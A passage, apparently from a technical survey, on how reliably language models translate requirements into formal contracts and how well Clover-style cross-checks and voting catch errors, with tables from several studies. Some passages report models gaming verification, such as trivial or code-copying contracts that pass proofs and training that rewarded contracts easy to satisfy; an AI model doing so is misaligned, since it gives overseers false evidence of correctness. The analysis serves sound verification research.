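To deal with such failures, the researchers added a repair procedure. When the formulas differ, a model acting as diagnoser reads the rule, both formulas and the back-translation, and identifies the first step that changed the meaning. The translating model then corrects that step and repeats the later ones, for up to three rounds. The table gives the number of rules whose two formulas agreed:

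| Rules | Translating model | Before repair | After repair, GPT-5.2 as diagnoser | After repair, Claude as diagnoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | – | 128 |
| 150 traffic | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 124 | 136 |
| 77 wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | – | 66 |
| 77 wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 60 | 72 |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own translations poorly. It identified the first step as the source of the error in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, so the procedure usually started again from the beginning. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 still did everything else, 24 more rules reached agreement. The number of model calls per successful repair also fell, from 14.6 to 7.9 for traffic rules and from 26.4 to 6.1 for wildlife rules.

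The prompt was partly responsible, because it told the diagnoser to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to consider all the steps together, it blamed the first step in only 9% of the traffic cases and 16% of the wildlife cases. They did not repeat the repairs with this prompt, so we don't know whether the new diagnoses were more accurate.

The formulas may have improved less than the agreement did, because correcting the second or third step leaves the first formula, the one a user would keep, unchanged. Claude blamed one of those two steps in about three quarters of its diagnoses of its own traffic translations and two thirds of those for wildlife. Where it was right, the repair removed a wrong rejection instead of correcting a faulty formula.

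After every kind of repair, 26 rules still failed in at least one combination of model and subject. Some needed a term that the prepared vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, numerical limits that depended on another quantity, or exceptions. For exceptions, the back-translation sometimes turned a suspended duty into a positive one, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

Amrollahi and colleagues also compared each rule with its back-translation using a small language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. The rule had drifted in about 16% of the cases where the formulas agreed and 28% of those where they differed. Agreement between the formulas is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the meaning survived.

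The 16% comes from 1,275 outcomes across 14 runs and does not refer to 227 separate rules, since the same rule can count many times. When Claude did the translating and diagnosing, the rate was 9.4% for traffic rules and 24.2% for wildlife rules. Some comparisons involve very few cases. For example, the 13.6% drift rate for traffic rules that Claude could not bring into agreement is three rules out of 22.

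The inference model is unreliable on this material. It learned from general English, and models of this type tend to rely on shared words, while back-translations often repeat technical terms from the prepared vocabulary. It classified the texts as equivalent in only 42% of cases where the formulas were equivalent, and in 38% of cases where they differed. It also often treated a wordier back-translation as a stricter rule, even when the formula was faithful. Some of the flagged 16% may therefore be correct, and there may be errors among the other 84%. To find the true error rate, people would have to compare the formulas with the rules by hand, which Amrollahi and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale.

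## How often combined and repeated checks accept a wrong program

Clover compensates for unreliable reconstructions by requiring a program to pass six checks, and it can run each check ten times. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. GPT-4 is unlikely to repeat a one-in-a-hundred slip in the next check, but if it always misreads a phrase, repeating the check won't expose the mistake. An appendix to the Clover paper separates the two cases in a small probability analysis.

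### The chance that one check accepts

Sun and colleagues analyse a single reconstruction check, such as doc2anno. In this check, GPT-4 writes a new contract from the docstring, x, and the new contract is compared with the original, y. The analysis assumes that this comparison is always right.

GPT-4 may write a different contract on each try. Suppose we sort all the contracts it could write into groups, with equivalent contracts in the same group. Each group then has a certain probability, and we can call the most probable one GPT-4's preferred translation of x. For "Returns the largest value in the array a", this should be the group of contracts that require both the bound and the membership postcondition, however they are worded. The analysis uses five quantities:

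| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c1 | how often y belongs to the preferred translation of x when x and y are consistent |
| c0 | how often y belongs to the preferred translation of x when x and y are inconsistent |
| l | a lower limit on the probability that one try produces the preferred translation |
| u | an upper limit on the probability that one try produces any particular other translation |
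| p_c | how often, at least, the limit l or u holds for a pair |

Sun and colleagues assume that c1 and p_c are close to 1 and that c0 and u are close to 0. They allow l to be much lower, for example 30%. Their theorem then gives these limits:

```
consistent pair:    P(accept) >= l * p_c * c1
inconsistent pair:  P(accept) <= u * p_c * (1 - c0) + (1 - p_c) * (1 - c0) + c0
```

The first line multiplies the probabilities of three conditions that together guarantee acceptance: the contract belongs to the preferred translation, the limit l holds, and the try produces that translation.

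The second line adds three terms, one for each way an inconsistent pair can pass. The last term, c0, covers wrong contracts that agree with the translation GPT-4 usually writes. Suppose a docstring asks for a positive number, meaning one above zero, and the contract wrongly allows zero. If GPT-4 usually translates "positive" as including zero, its new contract will match the wrong one. The middle term covers pairs for which the limit u does not hold. For both of these terms, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the check always accepts. The first term covers the remaining pairs, which pass only if GPT-4 happens to write an unlikely translation that matches the wrong contract.

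Here are the three terms for u = 0.01 and p_c = 0.95, with two values of c0:

| Way to pass | c0 = 0.02 | c0 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| unlikely translation matches | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| limit u does not hold | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| preferred translation is wrong in the same way | 0.020 | 0.300 |
| upper limit on acceptance | 0.078 | 0.342 |

These values are illustrative, since Sun and colleagues did not measure c0 or u separately. They argue that c0 is small in practice because a language model learns from human writing and so tends to understand text as people do.

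The mistakes in CloverBench do not settle this, because people planted them. When GPT-4 writes a wrong contract from a docstring, the most likely reason may be that it usually translates the docstring that way, and c0 could then be far higher. Clover rejected all 652 wrong programs that GPT-4 wrote from the docstrings, but Dafny alone may have rejected many of them, so the result does not show how often GPT-4 would repeat its own misreading.

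### What ten tries change

With k tries, of which one must succeed, an unlikely translation has more chances to appear. If the tries are independent, its probability rises from u to 1 − (1 − u)^k. For u = 0.01 and k = 10, this is about 0.096. A consistent pair benefits in the same way, with l in place of u. The next table uses the values above, with l = 0.30 and c1 = 0.98:

| Tries | Consistent pair passes, at least | Inconsistent pair passes, at most (c0 = 0.02) | Inconsistent pair passes, at most (c0 = 0.30) |
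|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Ten tries look worthwhile here if c0 is small, because they lead the check to accept most of the correct pairs. With a hundred tries, the check would accept almost no additional correct pairs and could accept most of the wrong ones.

Repetition never reduces c0, and it can make the check perform worse in those cases. If the preferred translation is wrong and has a probability of 30%, one try accepts the matching wrong contract 30% of the time, and ten tries accept it 97% of the time. The upper limit does not show this increase because it already counts such pairs as certain to pass.

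A stricter rule could have GPT-4 write ten contracts, group the equivalent ones and compare only the largest group with the original. This would remove most chance matches, but it would also more reliably select the translation GPT-4 writes most often, even when that translation is wrong. Only changing the model or its input can lower c0.

On CloverBench, anno2doc accepted every correct program in a single run (k = 1), so running it ten times could only add acceptances of faulty programs. Among the 60 programs whose contract and code had changed together, acceptances rose from 18 to 33.

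If each of those 60 programs had a 30% chance of being accepted on every run, about 58 would have been accepted at least once in ten runs. The actual number was much lower, which suggests that some programs passed easily while others failed almost every time. Repeated runs of a check are therefore far from independent across a collection of programs, and so are different checks.

### Why the six rates cannot be multiplied

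At k = 1, the rates at which Clover's six checks accept correct programs multiply to 0.59. If the checks were independent, about 36 of the 60 correct programs would have passed them all. Clover accepted 45, or 75%. Sun and colleagues explain that easy programs tend to pass every check, so the failures are concentrated in the same difficult programs. For this reason, they did not extend their theorem to all six checks.

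The effect is welcome for correct programs, but it is harmful when the same thing happens with faulty ones. Suppose two checks each accept a given faulty program with probability θ, which is high for subtle mistakes and low for obvious ones. Even if chance alone decides each outcome once θ is fixed, the rate for the whole collection is:

```
P(both checks accept) = average of θ^2
                      = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ
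```

Multiplying the two acceptance rates gives only the first term. The more the programs differ in difficulty, the larger the second term is, and the more the product understates the chance of accepting a wrong program.

For an invented example, take 1,000 faulty programs and three checks, each of which accepts 100 of them. If the checks are independent, one program in 1,000 passes all three. Now suppose that 100 of the programs contain a subtle mistake, and each check accepts 80 of those and 20 of the other 900:

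| | Accepted by each check | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| All programs equally hard to reject | 100 | 1 |
| 100 subtle mistakes, 900 obvious ones | 80 + 20 | 51 |

Measuring the checks separately would give the same 10% in both cases, but the second filter lets through about 50 times as many faulty programs. Adding three more checks of the same kind would still leave 26 faulty programs.

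Dependence between checks can also make a combined filter stronger. In CloverBench's class C3, where docstring and contract are too weak in the same way, the separate acceptance rates at k = 10 multiply to about 0.06. If the checks were independent, Clover would be expected to accept three or four of the 60 programs, but it accepted none. With a 6% chance per program, that would happen only about 2% of the time. One possible reason is that GPT-4 passes doc2anno in this class by following the weakened docstring literally, and a literal reading may make it easier to notice in code2doc that the code does more than the docstring says. With only 60 programs, luck is also a plausible explanation. Either way, the acceptance rate of a combination has to be measured by testing the combination.

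### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem in N-version programming long before language models. Several teams write the same program separately, all versions run on each input, and a vote decides the result. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Some of its supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other on huge numbers of inputs and treating the output as correct whenever both agreed. Clover's doc2code check relies on the same idea.

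Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirements. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes.

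Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared a version's 241 true-or-false results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, and counted any difference as a failure. Twenty-three versions were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed.

But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The table of joint failures shows that version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and that version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Version 20 therefore could not have supplied a correct answer to compare with any of version 8's wrong ones.

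Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson judged that the requirements were clear and that the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. People who work separately also misunderstand things in the same way, which weakens the argument that c0 must be small because language models understand text as people do.

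Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at UCLA reported that identical faults were rare in their own, more tightly managed experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the UCLA studies had tested whether failures were independent. They added that their versions were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments, and that two programs can fail on the same input even if their faults look unrelated.

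The reply also cites a study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The study used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part, but it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

Mark Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system also fails when it has no usable answer. In a consistency check, however, disagreement between two wrong programs exposes them, so a count of joint failures could exaggerate the risk of accepting a wrong program. It probably did so only slightly in this experiment, because a second analysis, with a separate vote on each of the 241 results, had the same outcome. In those votes, two wrong answers have to be identical.

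Knight and Leveson's result applied to one small program. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations based on independence had predicted, not that it was useless.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original requirements to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random inputs:

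| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but the agents' programs still failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In 121 pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the versions came from different agent systems. Most of the shared failures occurred because many programs, when finding the smallest circle around three points, computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

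Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. In 11,844 of the groups, no input caused a majority to fail. The other 5,452 groups could fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two versions failed, and the published averages imply that each group failed on about 416 of them. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one version, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times, but had little effect on the mistake that versions shared.

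The experiment covers only one program, whose requirements have been public for decades. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 competition problems, 12 models and five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The share was about 72% on edge cases (such as the largest permitted input), where a checker is most needed.

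They then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement possible if the programs failed independently. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of that possible improvement, and voting among five from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The benefit varied greatly between pairs of models. Groups of five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, achieved 69%, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without. Even for the most reliable pair, voting did not outperform the better of the two models alone.

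Programs that failed in different ways sometimes shared the same mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most relied on the same flawed shortcut.

### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

The main danger for a checker that compares results is that two models will be wrong in the same way. Multiple-choice questions make this easy to measure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer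 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of others. However, Kim and colleagues measured whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Mistakes in an answer key could also exaggerate how often accurate models share errors, since two models that are both right would then count as sharing an error.

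More recent studies outside programming also find that models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

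None of these studies measures c0 for contracts, but they suggest a way to think about it. If one model wrote a wrong contract because it misread the docstring, and another model checks it, c0 is roughly the probability that the checker also misreads the docstring, multiplied by the probability that its misreading matches the first model's. If the checker misreads half of the docstrings that the first model misread, and 60% of those misreadings match, as on the first leaderboard, c0 is 0.30. If only a third match, c0 is 0.17, and the upper limit on wrong acceptance for one try falls from 0.34 to 0.22. If 60% still match, c0 falls to 0.02 only when the checker misreads about 3% of the docstrings that the first model misread.

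A different model is therefore a better checker than the model that wrote the program, other things being equal, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than an independent check would be. The checker's ability matters too. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it approved the errors it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. A weak checker from another company could therefore reject many correct programs and still miss the shared mistakes. The sensible way to choose a checker is to test it on mistakes the author model has actually made.

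Checks that do not rely on a language model's reading avoid this source of dependence. One example is the proof that a contract permits only one result, although it cannot detect a misread docstring. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware engineering. Hardware designers look for ways all copies of a part could fail together and change the design to prevent them, instead of trusting that separate designs will differ.

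Very low error rates are especially hard to establish. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Even far less demanding targets are difficult to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a set of checks accepts at most one faulty program in a million, a tester would need about three million independent faulty programs, and the checks would have to reject all of them. Multiplying the error rates of the separate checks would require far fewer programs, but this is valid only if the checks are independent, and showing that to the same precision would require the large experiment anyway.

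## Mistakes that the docstring, contract and code share

Comparing a docstring, contract and code cannot reveal a mistake that all three contain. Such a mistake can begin in the docstring, pass from the code to the contract, or go unnoticed because the checker misreads the docstring in the same way as the author.

### One misreading in all six checks

Suppose a sports club stores its competitors' scores in an array and asks a model for a function that returns the second largest element. The club wants the score of the person in second place. For [5, 5, 3] that is 5, since two people share the top score. But the model takes "second largest" to mean the largest value below the maximum, which is 3. It writes this docstring and contract:

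```
// Returns the second largest element of the array a.
method SecondLargest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length && a[i] != a[j]
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] > m &&
          (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m || a[j] == a[i])
```

The precondition requires the array to contain at least two different values. The postconditions require that the result `m` is in the array, that some element `x` is larger than `m`, and that every element is either at most `m` or equal to `x`. For [5, 5, 3], only `m` = 3 satisfies them. The code finds the maximum in one loop and the largest value below it in another.

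If GPT-4 reads the docstring as the author did, Clover's six checks go like this:

| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| anno-sound | Dafny proves that the code meets the contract |
| anno-complete | GPT-4 writes code from the contract, and it returns 3 like the original |
| doc2code | GPT-4 writes code from the docstring, and it also returns 3 |
| code2doc | GPT-4 describes the result as the largest value below the maximum and judges this equivalent to the docstring |
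| doc2anno | GPT-4 writes a contract with the same meaning, and Dafny proves the two equivalent |
| anno2doc | GPT-4 describes the contract as it described the code and again finds a match |

Clover accepts the program. The proof that the contract permits only one result also succeeds, even though that result is wrong.

Even if GPT-4 sometimes reads the docstring as the club does, most checks still pass. Anno-sound and anno-complete do not use the docstring. In the two docstring comparisons, "the largest value below the maximum" does not contradict "the second largest element", and GPT-4 often overlooks differences that are not contradictions. Doc2code can expose the mistake only if a test input has a repeated maximum. Clover used five inputs for the array maximum. Two of them, [0, 0, 0] and [99], violate the precondition here, and both readings give the same results for the other three.

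Only doc2anno would then reject the program, because a contract that follows the club's reading allows 5 for [5, 5, 3]. Repeated tries weaken even this protection, since one matching contract in ten tries is enough to pass the check.

### Where shared mistakes come from

The club's problem began with an ambiguous docstring. There are other ways for all three artifacts to end up with the same mistake:

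| Source of the mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous docstring | "Second largest" when scores tie | The author and the checker choose the same unintended reading |
| Missing edge case | All three artifacts treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year | The function is wrong for 1900 and 2100 |
| Narrow precondition | `SecondLargest` does not admit [5, 5] | Nothing guarantees a result when the only two competitors tie |
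| Misled contract | A model bases the contract on faulty code | The contract presents the fault as intended behaviour |
| Wrong requirement | An engineer asks for the largest sensor reading but needs the strongest vibration | The artifacts correctly describe the wrong function |
| Unmentioned property | A function looks for duplicates by comparing every pair of elements | The result is right but may come too late |

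One program can have several of these problems. For example, the misreading of "second largest" also led to the narrow precondition, because an array whose values are all equal has no value below its maximum.

A narrow precondition also reduces what the other checks examine. Dafny proves nothing about the excluded inputs, Clover's test inputs must meet the precondition, and the comparison of postconditions covers only inputs that both contracts allow. Clover did find such preconditions in the MBPP-DFY-50 collection, but the docstrings there list their preconditions separately. The docstring for moving zeros to the end of an array states that there are no preconditions, while the contract requires at least two elements. The conflict would have been much less obvious if the docstring had been a single sentence about moving zeros.

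Running time is the clearest example of an unmentioned property. A contract for finding duplicates only needs to state that the result is true exactly when two positions hold equal values. A function that compares every pair meets this contract, but for a million different values it makes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the array first would reduce that to roughly 20 million, but both versions can pass all six checks.

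### Why Clover's authors expected them to be rare

Sun and colleagues concede in an appendix that Clover cannot detect an edge case missing from the docstring, contract and code alike. They considered such cases too rare to discuss in the main paper, because a model trained on human writing should understand a docstring as people do. If a model did misunderstand a basic term, for example by taking "sort" to mean "find the maximum", only a person could correct it. They add that Clover may need further breakthroughs, human involvement, or both.

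No shared mistake appeared in the experiments on CloverBench, but the benchmark's precise docstrings and short, familiar functions made one unlikely. A model's ability to understand text as people do also doesn't help when people disagree about what the text means. People could reasonably read "second largest" either way, and the model can't tell which meaning the club intends.

Some later evidence supports their view for short, carefully described problems. Feng and colleagues compared 188 contracts written by their LeetProof system with reference contracts, and judged that 97.4% matched the plain-language description. In three cases, vague wording led to a different but defensible contract. Another three contracts were inconsistent with the problem, two because of a wrong precondition. Studies that started from faulty code or used harder problems found many more mistakes.

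### Contracts that follow faulty code

A model that writes a contract for existing code may describe what the code does instead of what the requirement asks for. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. The study took 1,403 C programs, averaging 33 lines, from people's submissions to 500 programming competition problems. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 were faulty. The faulty programs all gave wrong answers, and the study excluded programs that failed by running too long.

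A model received the requirement and one program but was not told whether the program was correct. It wrote a contract and loop invariants in ACSL, a contract language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the contract. If the program is faulty, a contract that matches the requirement should make this proof fail.

These are the results for the 903 faulty programs:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
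|---|---|---|---|
| No valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Verified with a misled contract | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Verified with a weak contract | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| **Wrongly verified in total** | **83** | **33** | **69** |
| Failed verification, contract faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Failed verification, contract wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Failed verification, contract unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Frama-C wrongly verified 9.2% of the faulty programs with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, 3.7% with GPT-5.5's and 7.6% with DeepSeek's. These rates look low partly because Frama-C verified few programs of any kind. It verified only 73, 126 and 78 of the 500 correct ones, respectively. As a result, 53%, 21% and 47% of the programs it verified were faulty. The benchmark contains nearly twice as many faulty programs as correct ones, but with equal numbers, the shares would still be about 39%, 13% and 33%.

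Most of the wrong acceptances involved programs without loops. The 193 faulty programs of this kind account for 63 of GPT-5.4-mini's 83 wrong acceptances, 18 of GPT-5.5's 33, and 46 of DeepSeek's 69. Programs with nested loops produced almost none, but Frama-C also verified at most five of the 172 correct programs of that kind with any model's contracts. If models become better at writing loop invariants, Frama-C will verify more of the correct programs, but it may also accept more of the faulty ones.

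Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a contract that matched the requirement. With GPT-5.5, Frama-C rejected 694 faulty programs, but Wang and colleagues could classify only 235 of the contracts as faithful. A failed proof was therefore poor evidence that the contract captured what the user wanted.

### Misled or merely weak

Wang and colleagues turned the contracts into runtime checks and ran up to 40 tests to classify them. They called a verified contract weak if it let through at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers and stopped at most 10% of the runs with right ones, and misled otherwise.

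This rule is questionable. Frama-C had already proved the postconditions, so a run should normally violate a verified contract only if its input violates the precondition. As published, the rule would classify a contract as weak if it allowed every input and copied the faulty calculation exactly, although such a contract is plainly misled. The better evidence is a sample of 150 contracts that people classified by hand. They judged 48 misled and 27 weak, which supports the researchers' conclusion that misled contracts were more common.

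One of the study's correct programs shows why a model might copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus that starts as one cell and repeatedly grows by all the cells next to its sides. The code returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used this formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C verified the program immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the count recursively, as the requirement does, and Frama-C failed to prove that the recursive definition and the formula agree.

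The contract based on the requirement is better evidence that the code is correct, but the one that copies the code's formula is easier to prove, and would be just as easy to prove if the formula were wrong. Across all three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the correct programs when the model was given only the code, 18.5% when it was given both the requirement and the code, and 9.3% when it was given the requirement and only the function's first line.

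### What repair changed

Wang and colleagues tried to keep the contracts closer to the requirement with a method called RULER. The model first works out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then sees the code and writes the full contract. In the repair rounds, it can revise the contract using Frama-C's messages. A judge model decides when to stop, and it may keep a contract that fails verification, since the code may be wrong.

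The table combines the results for the three models:

| Method | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs given a faithful contract |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 277 of 1,500 | 676 of 2,709 |
| RULER without repair | 248 of 1,500 | 680 of 2,709 |
| RULER with repair | 364 of 1,500 | 799 of 2,709 |

Writing the requirement's conditions first made little difference by itself, perhaps because the model still saw the code before it wrote the final contract. Repair helped more, but the number of wrong, misled and weak contracts did not fall consistently. GPT-5.5 had the most faithful contracts after the first repair round. Repair increased its valid ACSL contracts from 727 to 846, but by the end it had 251 faithful contracts, compared with 256 without repair.

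When the code is correct, a failed proof is useful feedback because it means the contract or its invariants need work. But when the code is faulty and the contract is right, the proof should fail, and a model that keeps revising the contract until the proof succeeds will remove the condition that exposed the fault.

### The comparison with HoarePrompt

Wang and colleagues also compared contracts with HoarePrompt, which has a model describe the program's state step by step in plain language and then judge the code. HoarePrompt averaged a Matthews correlation of 0.58 on 557 of the programs, while the best contract-based method scored −0.45, much worse than guessing.

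The negative score exaggerates the difference. For this comparison, a faulty program counted as correctly rejected only if its contract was faithful, even if Frama-C had refused to verify the program. Someone using the verifier would see only whether the proof succeeded. The next table uses that simpler test, with the verification rates from the full set of 1,403 programs:

| Model | HoarePrompt accepted, correct programs | HoarePrompt accepted, faulty programs | Frama-C verified, correct programs | Frama-C verified, faulty programs |
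|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 6.4% | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78.5% | 24.9% | 15.6% | 7.6% |

HoarePrompt accepted more of the faulty programs than Frama-C did, but it also accepted far more of the correct ones. If half the programs were faulty, about 7% of those that HoarePrompt accepted with GPT-5.5 would be faulty, compared with 13% of those that Frama-C verified. HoarePrompt also did better on this measure with the other two models. A proof against a generated contract was therefore weaker evidence that a program was correct than a model's plain-language judgment, even though the proof was sound.

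With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single contract prompt. Its special treatment of loops, which had helped in Bouras and colleagues' original experiments, made the results worse here. The share of faulty programs that HoarePrompt accepted with GPT-5.5 rose from 6.4% to 34.5%.

### What the study leaves open about Clover

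The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may understate what the same models can do. Many of the 303 unclassified GPT-5.5 contracts used definitions that were too complex for the testing tool, and some may be faithful. So GPT-5.5's true share of faithful contracts could be anywhere from 26% to 60%, even if all the other labels are right. The labels agreed only moderately with the human classifications.

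More importantly for Clover, the study tested one generated contract per program instead of a three-way check. In Clover's doc2anno step, a model would write another contract from the requirement without seeing the code, which would probably expose many of the contracts where the code had misled the model. The step would also reject many correct programs, because contracts written without the code rarely led to a successful proof.

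The protection that cross-checking offers depends on a docstring that does not come from the code. If a model writes both the docstring and the contract from an old, faulty program, both can describe the fault as intended behaviour. The reconstructions then cannot reveal the fault, because there is no correct description to compare them with.

### Models that write their own contracts

Often there is no existing code, and the model writes everything from the user's requirement. Qian, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) with 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model first writes a contract, then code that must be proved to satisfy it. It cannot change the contract later to make the proof easier.

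For each problem, VeriCodeBench has a hidden list of conditions that a complete contract must cover. An SMT solver tests whether the model's postconditions imply the required ones. For preconditions, it tests whether the required ones imply the model's, so a model gets no credit for replacing a required precondition with a stricter one.

Four models wrote code that verified for an average of 71.0% of the problems, but the contract was also complete for only 44.1%. More than a third of the verified programs therefore had incomplete contracts. The gap was largest in C, where contracts also have to describe which parts of memory a function may use and change:

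| Language | Verified programs, four models combined | Verified programs with a complete contract |
|---|---|---|
| C | 225 of 400 | 67 of 400 |
| Java | 326 of 400 | 188 of 400 |
| Rust | 287 of 400 | 196 of 400 |
| Python | 298 of 400 | 252 of 400 |

In one Python problem, the function has to return `x` if a flag is true and `y` if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5's contract covered only the true case, so any result would have met the contract when the flag was false. The code can still be correct despite such an omission, but the model has the contract in its context when it writes the code, so the code may omit the same case.

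Repairing the code after a failed proof did little to increase the number of verified programs with complete contracts. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair increased the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete contract rose only from 8 to 11, so most of the additional proofs were for incomplete contracts.

Qian and colleagues also had the models list the requirement's separate conditions before writing the contract. This raised average coverage of the hidden conditions from 71.6% to 77.6%. Average verification fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, as more complete contracts can be harder to prove. Adding code repair brought the share of problems with both a proof and a complete contract to 49.1%.

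The number of successful proofs can hide incomplete contracts. In Rust, Kimi-K2.7-Code produced 91 verified programs from its own contracts and 91 from the researchers' reference contracts, but only 57 of the first 91 had a complete contract.

A contract that scores as complete on this measure may still exclude valid inputs. The solver checks whether the model's preconditions include the required ones, but unnecessary preconditions do not lower the score. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not rule out contracts that are too restrictive.

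Omissions are easier to find if the requirement mentions the missing behaviour. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a checker that matches each clause of a requirement to part of the contract. An expert examined 298 verified programs without seeing the checker's verdicts and agreed with its accept-or-reject decision on 290. But there is no clause to match when the requirement leaves out a case. If the requirement defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, a contract can cover every clause and still be wrong for 1900.

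Training can make weak contracts more common. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for successful verification learned to write contracts that were trivial to meet. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for contracts such as `ensures true`.

### Mistakes in reference contracts

Researchers often judge a model's contract by comparing it with a reference, but the reference can be wrong too. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write code and a proof from a formal contract, contains 12,504 contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The researchers translated many of the contracts between languages, had a model compare the translations with the originals, and inspected a random sample by hand.

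The manual inspection found a few contracts with trivial solutions. Some had lost conditions in translation, while others were incomplete because a person had left something out of the original plain-language description. The omissions in the original matter more here because even a perfect translation would preserve them, and no comparison of the description with the contract would reveal them.

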